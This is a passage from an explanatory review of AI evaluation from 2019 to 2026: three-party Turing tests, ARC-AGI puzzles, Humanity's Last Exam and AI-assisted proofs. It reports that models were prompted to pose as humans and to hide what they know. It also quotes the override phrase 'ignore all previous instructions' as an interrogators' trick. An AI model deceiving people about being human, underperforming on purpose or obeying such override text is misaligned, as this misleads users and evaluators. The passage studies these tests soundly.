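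Jones and Bergen counted this as a pass for GPT-4 because interrogators recognized it as a machine no more often than they would have by guessing. They judged real people human 67 percent of the time and GPT-4 54 percent, so a verdict of "human" had become weak evidence of a real person, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in an expanded version of the same paper, repeated the experiment with students and the newer GPT-4o. The students judged GPT-4o human 77 percent of the time and real people 71 percent, so a verdict of "human" was, if anything, slight evidence of a machine.

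An interrogator with a single partner can only compare that partner with a general idea of how people talk, and a very trusting interrogator may judge every partner human. When there are two partners and exactly one is a machine, the interrogator can compare them directly and has to choose which one is human.

### The three-party experiment

Jones and Bergen (2026) used this harder design in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They released their first results in March 2025, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the full version in May 2026. They preregistered the experiment, filing their hypotheses before collecting the data.

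The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human partner. The interrogator saw two chats side by side and had up to five minutes to decide which was with a person. Messages could be up to 300 characters long, and the machine's replies came after a short delay so that their speed wouldn't give it away. A typical chat had eight messages.

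A machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human. GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 each played games both with and without a persona prompt, an instruction to act as a particular kind of person.

| Machine | Students | Prolific participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
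| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

If interrogators could not tell a machine from a person at all, the machine would win half its games. Jones and Bergen therefore passed any model whose win rate was not significantly below 50 percent, meaning that chance could easily explain a shortfall. This rule is lenient when there are few games. In n games, a model fails only if its win rate is below roughly

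0.5 − 1.645 × √(0.25/n)

GPT-4.5 without a persona played 76 games with Prolific participants. With that many games, a win rate below about 41 percent counts as failing. It won 42 percent, so it narrowly avoided failing with this group, but it clearly failed with the students.

Careless participants could also produce a false pass, since an interrogator who guesses picks the machine as the human half the time. To check for this, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. If interrogators couldn't recognize even ELIZA, the experiment would show nothing about the newer models. They recognized it in about three-quarters of games.

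GPT-4.5 with a persona passed without a lenient rule. Interrogators identified it correctly in only 27 percent of its 254 games, far below the 70 percent that Turing had forecast for 2000. The 95 percent Wilson confidence interval for how often they judged it human is 67 to 78 percent, compared with 19 to 51 percent for Eugene Goostman. LLaMa-3.1's result is less certain, because it beat its human rivals among Prolific participants but narrowly lost to them among students.

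### How a machine can seem more human than a person

Interrogators in this test chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time and the real person competing with it only 27 percent of the time. A perfect copy of an average participant would have won about half the time, so GPT-4.5 must have behaved differently from the participants. Interrogators responded to the difference but took it as a sign that GPT-4.5 was the human, the same kind of mistake readers made with ChatGPT's poems.

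In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) take such results as a sign of a faulty experiment. They discuss the 54 percent result from 2024 and argue that a machine should never outperform people at seeming human.

Jones and Bergen reply that an interrogator can only judge how well each partner fits the interrogator's own idea of a person. Some people fit that idea better than others, so if two people competed, the one with the more distinctive manner might win most of the time. A machine can likewise score above 50 percent by fitting the idea better than most people do. This is a good defense of the experiment, but it also means that GPT-4.5 was distinguishable from the participants, whereas a score of 50 percent would suggest that it was not.

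### The persona

Even without a persona, the models were told that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human. They also received the rules, recent news and some facts that participants would know, such as the payment or the current psychology courses. The persona prompt also instructed them to act like a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

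Jones and Bergen chose this prompt after trying five prompts and seven models in a preliminary study, then tested it on new participants. This avoided the problem with the Goostman announcement, which reported the best of five programs from a single contest.

The persona roughly doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, from 36 to 73 percent. GPT-4o had a persona in the two-party test, where it did very well with students, but none in this one, which explains why it appears at the bottom of the table. The gap between GPT-4.5 at 73 percent and GPT-4o at 21 percent is therefore weak evidence of which model is better.

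Goostman's persona excused a weak program's mistakes. A modern chatbot is more likely to be recognized because it writes too well and knows too much, and GPT-4.5's persona made it write more casually. The persona also gave it no special excuse among the students, since the humans it competed against were about 21 on average and many presumably wrote in much the same way.

### What interrogators asked

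Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games, asking about jobs or what their partner had done that day. They asked about opinions, feelings, humor or experiences in half the games, and asked directly whether their partner was human in 19 percent. They tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing had expected them to, in only 12 percent.

The most successful interrogators typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or tried a known trick for disrupting language models, such as telling the partner to ignore all previous instructions. Few people tried either, and those who did may simply have been better interrogators. Questions about the weather and human experience worked worst. In the 2024 experiment, interrogators who asked about human experience had been right 75 percent of the time, but models learn from an enormous amount of writing about experiences such as love and grief.

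Interrogators mostly explained their verdicts by citing writing style and the flow of the conversation. Some of the most accurate verdicts came from interrogators who decided that a partner was human because it didn't know something any AI would know. The students did somewhat better than the Prolific participants, perhaps because they could ask each other about campus slang and places to eat lunch, but most still chose GPT-4.5 over a fellow student as the human.

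### Longer conversations

Five minutes is little time to identify a machine, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new Prolific participants and conversations of exactly 15 minutes, which typically had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they gave GPT-5 the same persona and used it instead. GPT-5 won 59 percent of its games, LLaMa-3.1 won 56 percent and ELIZA won 17 percent, so both language models passed again.

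The extra time may have helped interrogators a little. Among Prolific participants, LLaMa-3.1's win rate was nine percentage points lower than in the five-minute games, and ELIZA's about ten points lower. Chance could explain either drop, though it is less likely to explain both. GPT-5's result can't be compared this way because it did not play the shorter games.

Other researchers have reported much better detection. Rahimov and colleagues describe a three-party experiment without a time limit in which interrogators identified GPT-4 Turbo 97 percent of the time. Ricardo Restrepo Echavarría ran another experiment over WhatsApp, in which interrogators had about seven minutes and were right in nine of ten trials. Both experiments used older models and different procedures, so the extra time is only one possible explanation.

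The 15-minute result shows that the models could pass even when interrogators had more than five minutes. It is weaker evidence about the two-hour interviews that the Kurzweil–Kapor bet requires. Jones and Bergen list tests of an hour or more as future work.

### Would better judges catch the machine?

The interrogators had no training and earned nothing extra for a correct answer. Rahimov and colleagues tried to motivate theirs with a 50-cent bonus for being right. The human partner earned the same bonus and so had a reason to help. Testers talked to a person and a machine at once for five minutes, and took a short quiz to show that they understood the instructions. They identified a machine with a persona 71 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent in a simpler version with one partner, two minutes and no bonus.

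This result supports the view that a stricter test is harder to pass, but it can't show which of the changes mattered. The machine was also a version of Llama with only about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), compared with 405 billion for the LLaMa-3.1 that Jones and Bergen tested. The 71 percent figure comes from only 31 testers, which gives a confidence interval of about 53 to 84 percent.

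Rahimov and colleagues also complain that Jones and Bergen's interrogators recognized ELIZA only 76 percent of the time, which suggests that many weren't trying. Some probably were just guessing, which pulls every win rate toward 50 percent. That may have raised ELIZA's score and helped LLaMa-3.1 pass, but it can only have lowered GPT-4.5's win rate, which was 73 percent. Other interrogators had a reason for choosing ELIZA as the human, including one who thought an AI would never be so rude.

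Jones and Bergen found that people who said they knew a lot about language models, or used chatbots often, were not consistently better interrogators. This seems to conflict with Jenna Russell's result for heavy users of language models who judged articles. But an article gives a reader far more text than a few short messages, and Jones and Bergen did not specifically recruit experts.

Software judges the same conversations much more accurately than the original interrogators did. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) gave automated judges 557 pairs of transcripts from the five-minute games. The interrogators had judged 55 percent of these pairs correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 judged 78 percent correctly, and GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns typical of language models, judged 89 percent correctly.

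Giving the machine a persona lowered Claude's accuracy from 96 to 59 percent and people's from 69 to 40 percent. GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed. It had trouble only with ELIZA, whose stock phrases don't resemble a language model's writing. Claude recognized ELIZA every time.

These results show that GPT-4.5's messages contained clues that a machine had written them, but interrogators missed or misread them. The model still passed, because Turing's test relies on the judgment of human interrogators. The results don't show whether people could learn to use the clues.

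Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, studied this question with written answers instead of live chat. More than 3,800 human judges each compared a person's answer to a question about a short story with a GPT model's. A simple statistical formula based on features such as length, punctuation and typing errors identified the source 98 percent of the time for GPT-4 and about 93 percent for GPT-5. People beat chance with both models but found GPT-5 much harder to identify. As a judge, GPT-5 did far better than people, mainly by associating heavy punctuation and repetition with AI and typing errors with humans. A persona prompt that asks for careless typing could remove some of these clues.

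People are still better at telling AI from humans when they can ask questions. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, showed students 500 transcripts from the first online experiment. The students were right 49 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the people who had asked the questions. The students judged the best version of GPT-4 human 78 percent of the time and real people only 58 percent. The two groups of judges came from different populations, which may account for part of the gap. But people who read other people's conversations on social media, like the students, can't ask questions.

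Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology, paying interrogators for correct verdicts, and letting them practice with feedback. Any of these changes would directly test the objection about untrained judges. Even if trained interrogators reliably recognized the models, the results would still apply to ordinary people, who are the ones likely to encounter a chatbot posing as a human.

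### Who deserves the credit for the persona

Critics can argue that credit for passing the test belongs to the people who wrote the persona prompt, since GPT-4.5 failed with the students when it had to work out for itself how to seem human. Jones and Bergen answer that every program needs instructions, including ELIZA, and that a language model with none would admit to being an AI. Developers could also train the same behavior into a model, making the prompt unnecessary.

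Jones and Bergen accept part of the criticism, however. The models could imitate a person convincingly but could not work out which kind of person to imitate. In the announcement from UC San Diego, Bergen said that the models may lack "the ability to figure out what it would take to appear human-like." Having a newer model write its own persona could show whether this is still true. It would also be fair to ask some of the human partners to act like an introverted 19-year-old, because Jones and Bergen suspect that people might then match GPT-4.5's score.

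A related complaint is that the models succeed by hiding what they know. The 2024 prompt told GPT-4 not to seem too knowledgeable, especially about languages and mathematics. Turing had expected machines to make deliberate mistakes, so his test allows this. But it is odd that a system can pass a test of intelligence more easily by seeming less capable, and more data on win rates will not resolve that problem.

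Jones and Bergen reply that slang and bad grammar can't be the whole explanation, because a machine has to seem more human than a real person in the same game. That is a good reason to think the models imitate people well, but it doesn't show that they passed because of their intelligence, and the low scores suggest that intelligence wasn't the reason. GPT-4o can write computer programs and summarize legal documents, yet without a persona it did no better than ELIZA.

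### A quiet reception

Goostman's supposed pass at the Royal Society had been world news. The society held a meeting for the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper in October 2025, seven months after Jones and Bergen released much stronger evidence of a pass. Communications of the ACM's *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test* reports that the mathematicians, philosophers and historians there wanted to retire the test as an unhelpful distraction, because people are too easily fooled into thinking a machine is intelligent. In *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?*, Ball contrasts the experts' near-unanimous judgment with the popular belief that passing is an important threshold.

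The experts' complaint dates back to ELIZA, so they had a better reason for dropping the test than that a machine had passed it. The public probably paid little attention because, after more than two years of ChatGPT, people learned little new from the result.

Jones and Bergen think the Turing test now measures humanlikeness more than intelligence. In 1950, poor reasoning seemed likely to give a machine away. Computers have since become very good at arithmetic and chess, and people look for humor, warmth and personality instead. Jones and Bergen still want to keep the test, and they regard a pass as some evidence of intelligence, to weigh alongside other tests.

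They also consider the test useful for measuring whether a machine can replace a person in a short conversation without anyone noticing, which matters for customer service and for friendships formed online. The test measures deception too, and Jones called it "a game about lying for the models." Both researchers worry about fraud and political manipulation by what Daniel Dennett called counterfeit people.

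A machine that passes the Turing test may not keep passing, because the test's difficulty depends on what people expect of machines. As interrogators come to expect more of AI, they mistake more real people for machines, which helps the machine in a three-party test. But they may also learn the machine's habits and identify it more often. Jones and Bergen quote the writer Brian Christian, who was once one of the humans in a Turing test contest. Christian thought the test to watch would be the one held the year after a machine first passed, when people would try to win it back.

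## Puzzles, examinations and open problems, 2019 to 2026

A machine can do better in a Turing test by hiding what it knows, so the test is a poor measure of reasoning. While Jones and Bergen were running their Turing tests, other researchers were writing puzzles and exam questions with one right answer that a language model should not be able to give from memory. AI companies later turned to mathematical problems that nobody had solved.

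### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet, a Google engineer who had created the popular programming library Keras, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task reveals little about intelligence. A developer can buy skill with enough built-in knowledge or enough practice. Deep Blue's builders supplied the knowledge, while AlphaGo practiced on millions of positions. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Without its finer details, his formula averages this quantity over many tasks:

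(skill reached × difficulty of generalizing) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalization difficulty is high when a task differs greatly from anything the system has practiced. If two systems play a new game equally well, but one needed ten minutes of play and the other a million games, the faster learner is more intelligent. Chollet defined these quantities using the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs, which nobody can calculate in general. Researchers can therefore use the formula as a guide for designing tests, but they cannot compute it for a particular model.

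To put the definition into practice, Chollet published a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, later renamed ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids made of colored squares. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Here is a small puzzle in this style, with a digit for each color and 0 for an empty square:

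```
Example 1           Example 2           Test
4 0 0     0 0 0     4 0 2     0 0 0     3 6 2     ? ? ?
0 0 2  →  0 0 0     0 0 0  →  4 0 0     0 0 8  →  ? ? ?
0 0 0     0 0 0     5 0 0     5 0 0     0 5 0     ? ? ?
0 0 0     4 0 2     0 0 0     0 0 2     0 0 0     ? ? ?
```

A rule that fits both examples is that colored squares fall, except for 5s, which stay fixed and hold up whatever lands on them. The first example alone would also fit a rule that moves every colored square to the bottom row, but in the second the 5 stays where it is and the 4 lands on top of it. In the test grid, the 3 falls to the bottom and the 6 lands on the 5. The 2 and the 8 are in the same column, and neither example has two movable squares in one column, but anyone who knows that solid objects can't pass through each other will leave the 2 on top of the 8. The rows of the answer, from top to bottom, are 000,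 060, 052 and 308.

The puzzle requires only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as counting, simple geometry and the idea of a solid object, which children have by about age four. Memorizing the answer doesn't help, because the next puzzle has a different rule. Real ARC grids can be as large as 30 by 30. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the original hidden test puzzles scored 97 and 98 percent.

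### ARC-AGI-1 and o3

Programs did badly at these puzzles for years. The benchmark foundation's later paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that the winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20 percent of them by trying huge numbers of combinations of handwritten operations. Making language models larger brought little improvement. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 percent. It was one of the first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning and can correct a mistaken guess before they answer.

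Chollet called o3's result "a genuine breakthrough." *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that o3 was not AGI. An ARC solver can check any proposed rule against the examples before answering, so a system with enough computing power can succeed by trying a great many rules. People usually can't test solutions to real problems in advance. The score is also less impressive by Chollet's standard of efficiency, since OpenAI had trained o3 on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles and the best run used 172 times as much computation as one that scored 75.7 percent.

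A much smaller system has since strengthened this objection. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, trained only on ARC data. It solved 76 percent of the public test puzzles after about four hours on one graphics processor. Like Deep Blue, it can do nothing else, so a high score on ARC-AGI-1 does not prove general intelligence.

The benchmark worked better as an early warning. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper credits it with detecting the arrival of reasoning models, because language models that couldn't reason kept failing it. The foundation is judging its own test, but the order of events supports its claim, because o3's score came before reasoning models made coding agents widely useful in 2025.

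### ARC-AGI-2 and a new form of overfitting

The second version, released in March 2025, kept the format but often combined several rules in one puzzle. People needed about 300 seconds per puzzle, up from 30. In May 2025 o3 scored 3 percent. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent at 50 cents a puzzle, according to figures that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

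Small teams made similar progress. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 percent in that year's contest with open-source systems that can run offline. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25 percent, while the previous year's winner scored 24 percent.

Chollet and colleagues think part of the rise came from a new form of overfitting. In the familiar form, a model memorizes its training examples and then fails on new ones, so a secret set of test puzzles exposes it. But a reasoning model can also benefit from practice on puzzles that are similar but not identical to the test puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the ARC style, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the secret puzzles will closely resemble ones the model has practiced on.

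Chollet and colleagues cite clear evidence that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had learned from a lot of ARC material. While working on a grid of numbers, the model wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. ARC uses the same colors for those numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor any colors. Chollet and colleagues admit that they can't say how much this training raised the model's score, or whether it was deliberate.

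### How ARC-AGI-3 counts success

The third version, the set of unexplained games released in March 2026, was supposed to make such practice less useful. The foundation published only 25 of the 135 games and gave the 110 private ones largely different mechanics. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols.

The scoring rewards efficiency as well as success. If a capable human player finishes a level in h actions and the model needs a actions, the model's score for that level is

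(h / a)²

up to a cap slightly above the human standard. A model that needs 20 actions where the person needed 10 gets 25 percent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels the weights run from 1 to 5, so a model that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40 percent.

To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used about five times as many actions as people need. A model that finished every level just within this limit would still score about 4 percent, so the models that scored below 1 percent at launch had failed most levels rather than finishing them slowly.

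The claim that people can solve all the games does not mean that a typical person would complete every one. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered it for the benchmark if at least two finished it. Many games had six or more successful players.

| Benchmark | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Contest winner | about 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 | 87.5% |
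| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
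| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |

In July 2026 the blogger Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called the score of 7.8 percent both scandalously bad and scandalously good. It was far below what people achieve, but about 18 times the 0.43 percent of OpenAI's previous model. He extended the trend and expected models to saturate the test by the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra saturated it in early September, using an adapted setup.

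When the benchmark came out, Chollet said that any rapid improvement would represent real progress toward AGI, according to Semafor. Some evidence suggests that part of the improvement was narrower than that. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format had become public. On a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 only tied with other leading models. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor. One would expect this pattern from a model that had practiced the genre, although nobody outside Anthropic knows how the company trained it.

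### Why the setup changes the score

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3 and 100 percent on an adapted one that kept its reasoning from earlier turns, as was also done for GPT-6 Astra. On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes, like a person who forgets the game after every move and has to rely on a notebook.

Forgetting also raises costs. ARC Prize reported that, at one level of reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8 percent on the standard setup for $40,705 and 99.9 percent on the adapted one for $18,817.

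Some adaptations effectively give the model the answers. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes software from Duke University that raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game and left it at 0 on another. The software's designers had studied a few of the public games, and their strategies carried over to some games but not others. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejects setups built for the benchmark but accepts general features that every customer can use, even if those features differ between companies.

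The standard setup is better for comparing companies. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on that setup with 81.2 percent, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, in the annual results ARC Prize published in December 2026. The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing models with people, since human players keep their memory between moves.

### When no such puzzle is left

In December 2024, just after o3 succeeded on the first set of ARC puzzles, Chollet said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create a task that is easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. On this view, each ARC version is an attempt to find such a task, and a perfect score only means that the designers have to look for another.

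Chollet announced his criterion in advance, and the foundation previewed ARC-AGI-3 in July 2025, about a year before models reached 90 percent on ARC-AGI-2. This weakens the objection that replacing every beaten test is an example of the AI effect. The criterion also has an advantage over any fixed test, because a developer can't train a model for a task that nobody has invented yet.

Its weakness is that it requires proving a negative. Designers may run out of ideas because no such task exists, or because they weren't clever enough to find one. People can, however, measure how long each test lasts. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years, ARC-AGI-2 at most 16 months and ARC-AGI-3 about five months on the adapted setup. Meanwhile, making a test became so much work that the foundation needed its own game studio.

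The next version, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will target an "invention gap," with tasks that require new ideas. These tasks will fit the criterion of being easy for people and hard for machines only if they call for small inventions that ordinary people can make. Puzzles on a screen also leave out physical skills, and folding laundry at a store employee's speed would already be a good candidate for a task that meets the criterion.

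### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam requires a great deal of specialized knowledge, which the ARC puzzles avoid as far as possible. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the company Scale AI collected its questions, about 2,500 in all, from nearly 1,000 specialists. One asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) reported a best score of 8 percent on the test it describes. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, with tools such as web search. The starting score was low partly because the organizers had tried each question on the leading models and kept only those that the models failed. Any exam put together this way would begin with a very low score, even on an easy subject such as spelling. The low starting score is therefore weaker evidence of the distance between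 models and human experts than it seems.

"Humanity's Last Exam" states that a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed questions with known answers, but would not by itself show that a system could do research on its own or was an AGI. The exam hasn't failed as a signal on those terms, though its name suggested something much more final.

The exam's official answers are not entirely reliable. In 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that 29 percent had answers that conflicted with published research. The exam's makers arrived at a lower figure, but a model that scored close to 100 percent would still probably have learned some wrong answers. Most of the questions are also public, so a model with web access may find the answers online.

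### Olympiad gold

Somebody could have written down the answers to exam questions like these before the test, but the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, sets six new problems every year and requires full proofs. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six within the time limit for human contestants, scoring 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal.

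In 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected AI to progress more smoothly, compared predictions to work out how much evidence a gold medal would provide. Christiano gave AI less than an 8 percent chance of winning gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent. A gold medal was therefore at least twice as likely under Yudkowsky's view of AI progress. Someone who had found the two views equally plausible should have raised their confidence in Yudkowsky's modestly, from 50 percent to about 67 percent.

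Many mathematicians were unimpressed, since olympiad problems are designed to have short solutions. *AI首次獨立破解30年數學懸案！* (2025), an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, quotes Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University. She wrote that mathematics depends on proofs that pass logical checking, and that computer systems were still a long way from producing them for her own research problems. Within days the company Harmonic announced that its system had solved a problem posed by Paul Erdős and had written the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, replied that the proof was short and fairly easy and might have been in the training data.

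### Navier–Stokes and VP ≠ VNP

Nobody could say that about the proofs of 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (how thick it is) and f any outside force, such as stirring. The prize problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth forever, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's proof of September 2026 shows that the speed can become infinite when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official wording allows such a force, but many mathematicians cared more about the case where f is zero. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a stronger proof that covers that case, also with a great deal of help from AI.

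People had thought that solving a Millennium Prize Problem would show that AI could do original research at the highest level. OpenAI's result partly supports this, but the method was unlike a mathematician's. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. ARC Prize concluded that AI can now work through open problems exhaustively once someone has stated them formally. This is a major ability, but research also includes choosing and stating the problem.

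An unsolved problem has no published answer for a model to memorize, but an idea for solving it can still leak. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up its method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

On November 23 Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about how hard certain formulas are to calculate. A two-by-two table of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d below has the determinant ad − bc and the permanent ad + bc. For larger tables, both are sums with one term for every way of choosing one number from each row and column. For a table with 20 rows, each sum has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes only a few thousand steps. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications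 needed to calculate it grows faster than any fixed power of the number of rows.

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called it "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year." But hardly anyone outside the field had named the problem as a sign of advanced AI. There are thousands of open problems, and companies announce only the ones their models solve, so solving a problem that people singled out beforehand is better evidence of advanced AI.

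### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis was such a problem. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

extended to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function equals zero at the negative even numbers and at infinitely many other points. Riemann conjectured that all the others have a real part of exactly 1/2. If so, the prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as they can be. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis guarantees that a standard formula for estimating their number is off by no more than about 1.1 million.

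In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, in which the real parts of the zeros need only stay below some fixed number less than 1. On November 20, the same day as his result on fluids, Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had developed with Claude over about six weeks. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean community confirmed it the next day, using several independently written checking programs.

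In an account quoted by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he combined two ideas in a simple setting and directed Claude to the right place to apply them, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. Claude therefore did not work alone, but it did more than assist, since Alpöge says he doesn't yet understand all of the proof.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* recalls a scenario in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in which an AI told to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware. Bostrom used it to illustrate how a harmless goal could lead to disaster, not to predict how capable an AI would have to be to find a proof. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that part of the problem's value was that mathematicians were fairly sure a solution would need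 a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

It is still unclear whether the proof contains such novelty. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said that OpenAI's October proof used many things people had already toyed with, but that the full proof looked completely different at first glance. Specialists are now trying to turn the code into an explanation that people can follow.

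Yudkowsky said that people had named the hypothesis in advance, more clearly than any other mathematical result, as a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI." He expects the methods to generalize to anything that developers can definitely test, including improvements to AI itself. Elon Musk said that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun replied that AI still can't drive under all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in 20 hours, and that no robot comes close to an eight-year-old (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026).

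LeCun's examples are a good answer to Musk, since a superintelligence should be able to drive anywhere, but they don't answer Yudkowsky, who was warning about tasks whose results a computer can check. Lean can check at once whether a model's proof is correct, and a score shows whether a change to a training program helped. Driving and housework have no check that is as quick and easy. Chollet and colleagues had already concluded that AI can reliably automate a task when the model knows enough about the subject and gets feedback it can verify. If they are right, the proof is strong evidence about AI research, weaker evidence about most other work and hardly any about robots.

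Mathematicians disagreed about what a proof is for. James Maynard, a Fields Medal winner at Oxford, was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether Alpöge can receive its prize, because it wrote its rules before AI could do such work. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that Brian Conrad, who supervised the person who wrote a rival, unfinished proof without AI, criticized Alpöge for releasing something he did not fully understand.

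### The Einstein test

In all these problems, someone else had already decided what to prove. Demis Hassabis proposed a test in which the machine would have to find the theory on its own. The News' *New AGI benchmark* (2026) reports that the test would train an AI system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis said a system that could do this would be AGI.

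One objection is that almost no human could pass this test, so failing it would not show that a system falls short of people in general. Hassabis can reply that he defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities humans have, and that these include Einstein's. But by that definition, passing the test is not enough. A system might be brilliant at physics and still lack other human cognitive abilities, just as the models that prove famous conjectures have trouble with ordinary tasks.

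The choice of 1911 also makes the test easier than its name suggests. Einstein had published his central idea in 1907: a person in free fall feels no weight, so gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable within a small space. In 1911 he used it to predict that gravity bends light. Training data up to that year would include both papers and the geometry of curved spaces that he later needed. The system would still have to infer that gravity is the curvature of space and time, and then find the equations.

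In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Hassabis's own company, doubts that language models could make the kind of leap Einstein made. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies a rule. If rain wets the street and it has rained, then the street is wet. Induction infers that rule from many streets that were wet after rain. Abduction guesses a cause, such as a burst pipe, for one unexpectedly wet street. Zahavy argues that language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction, but structurally incapable of the abduction that new theories require.

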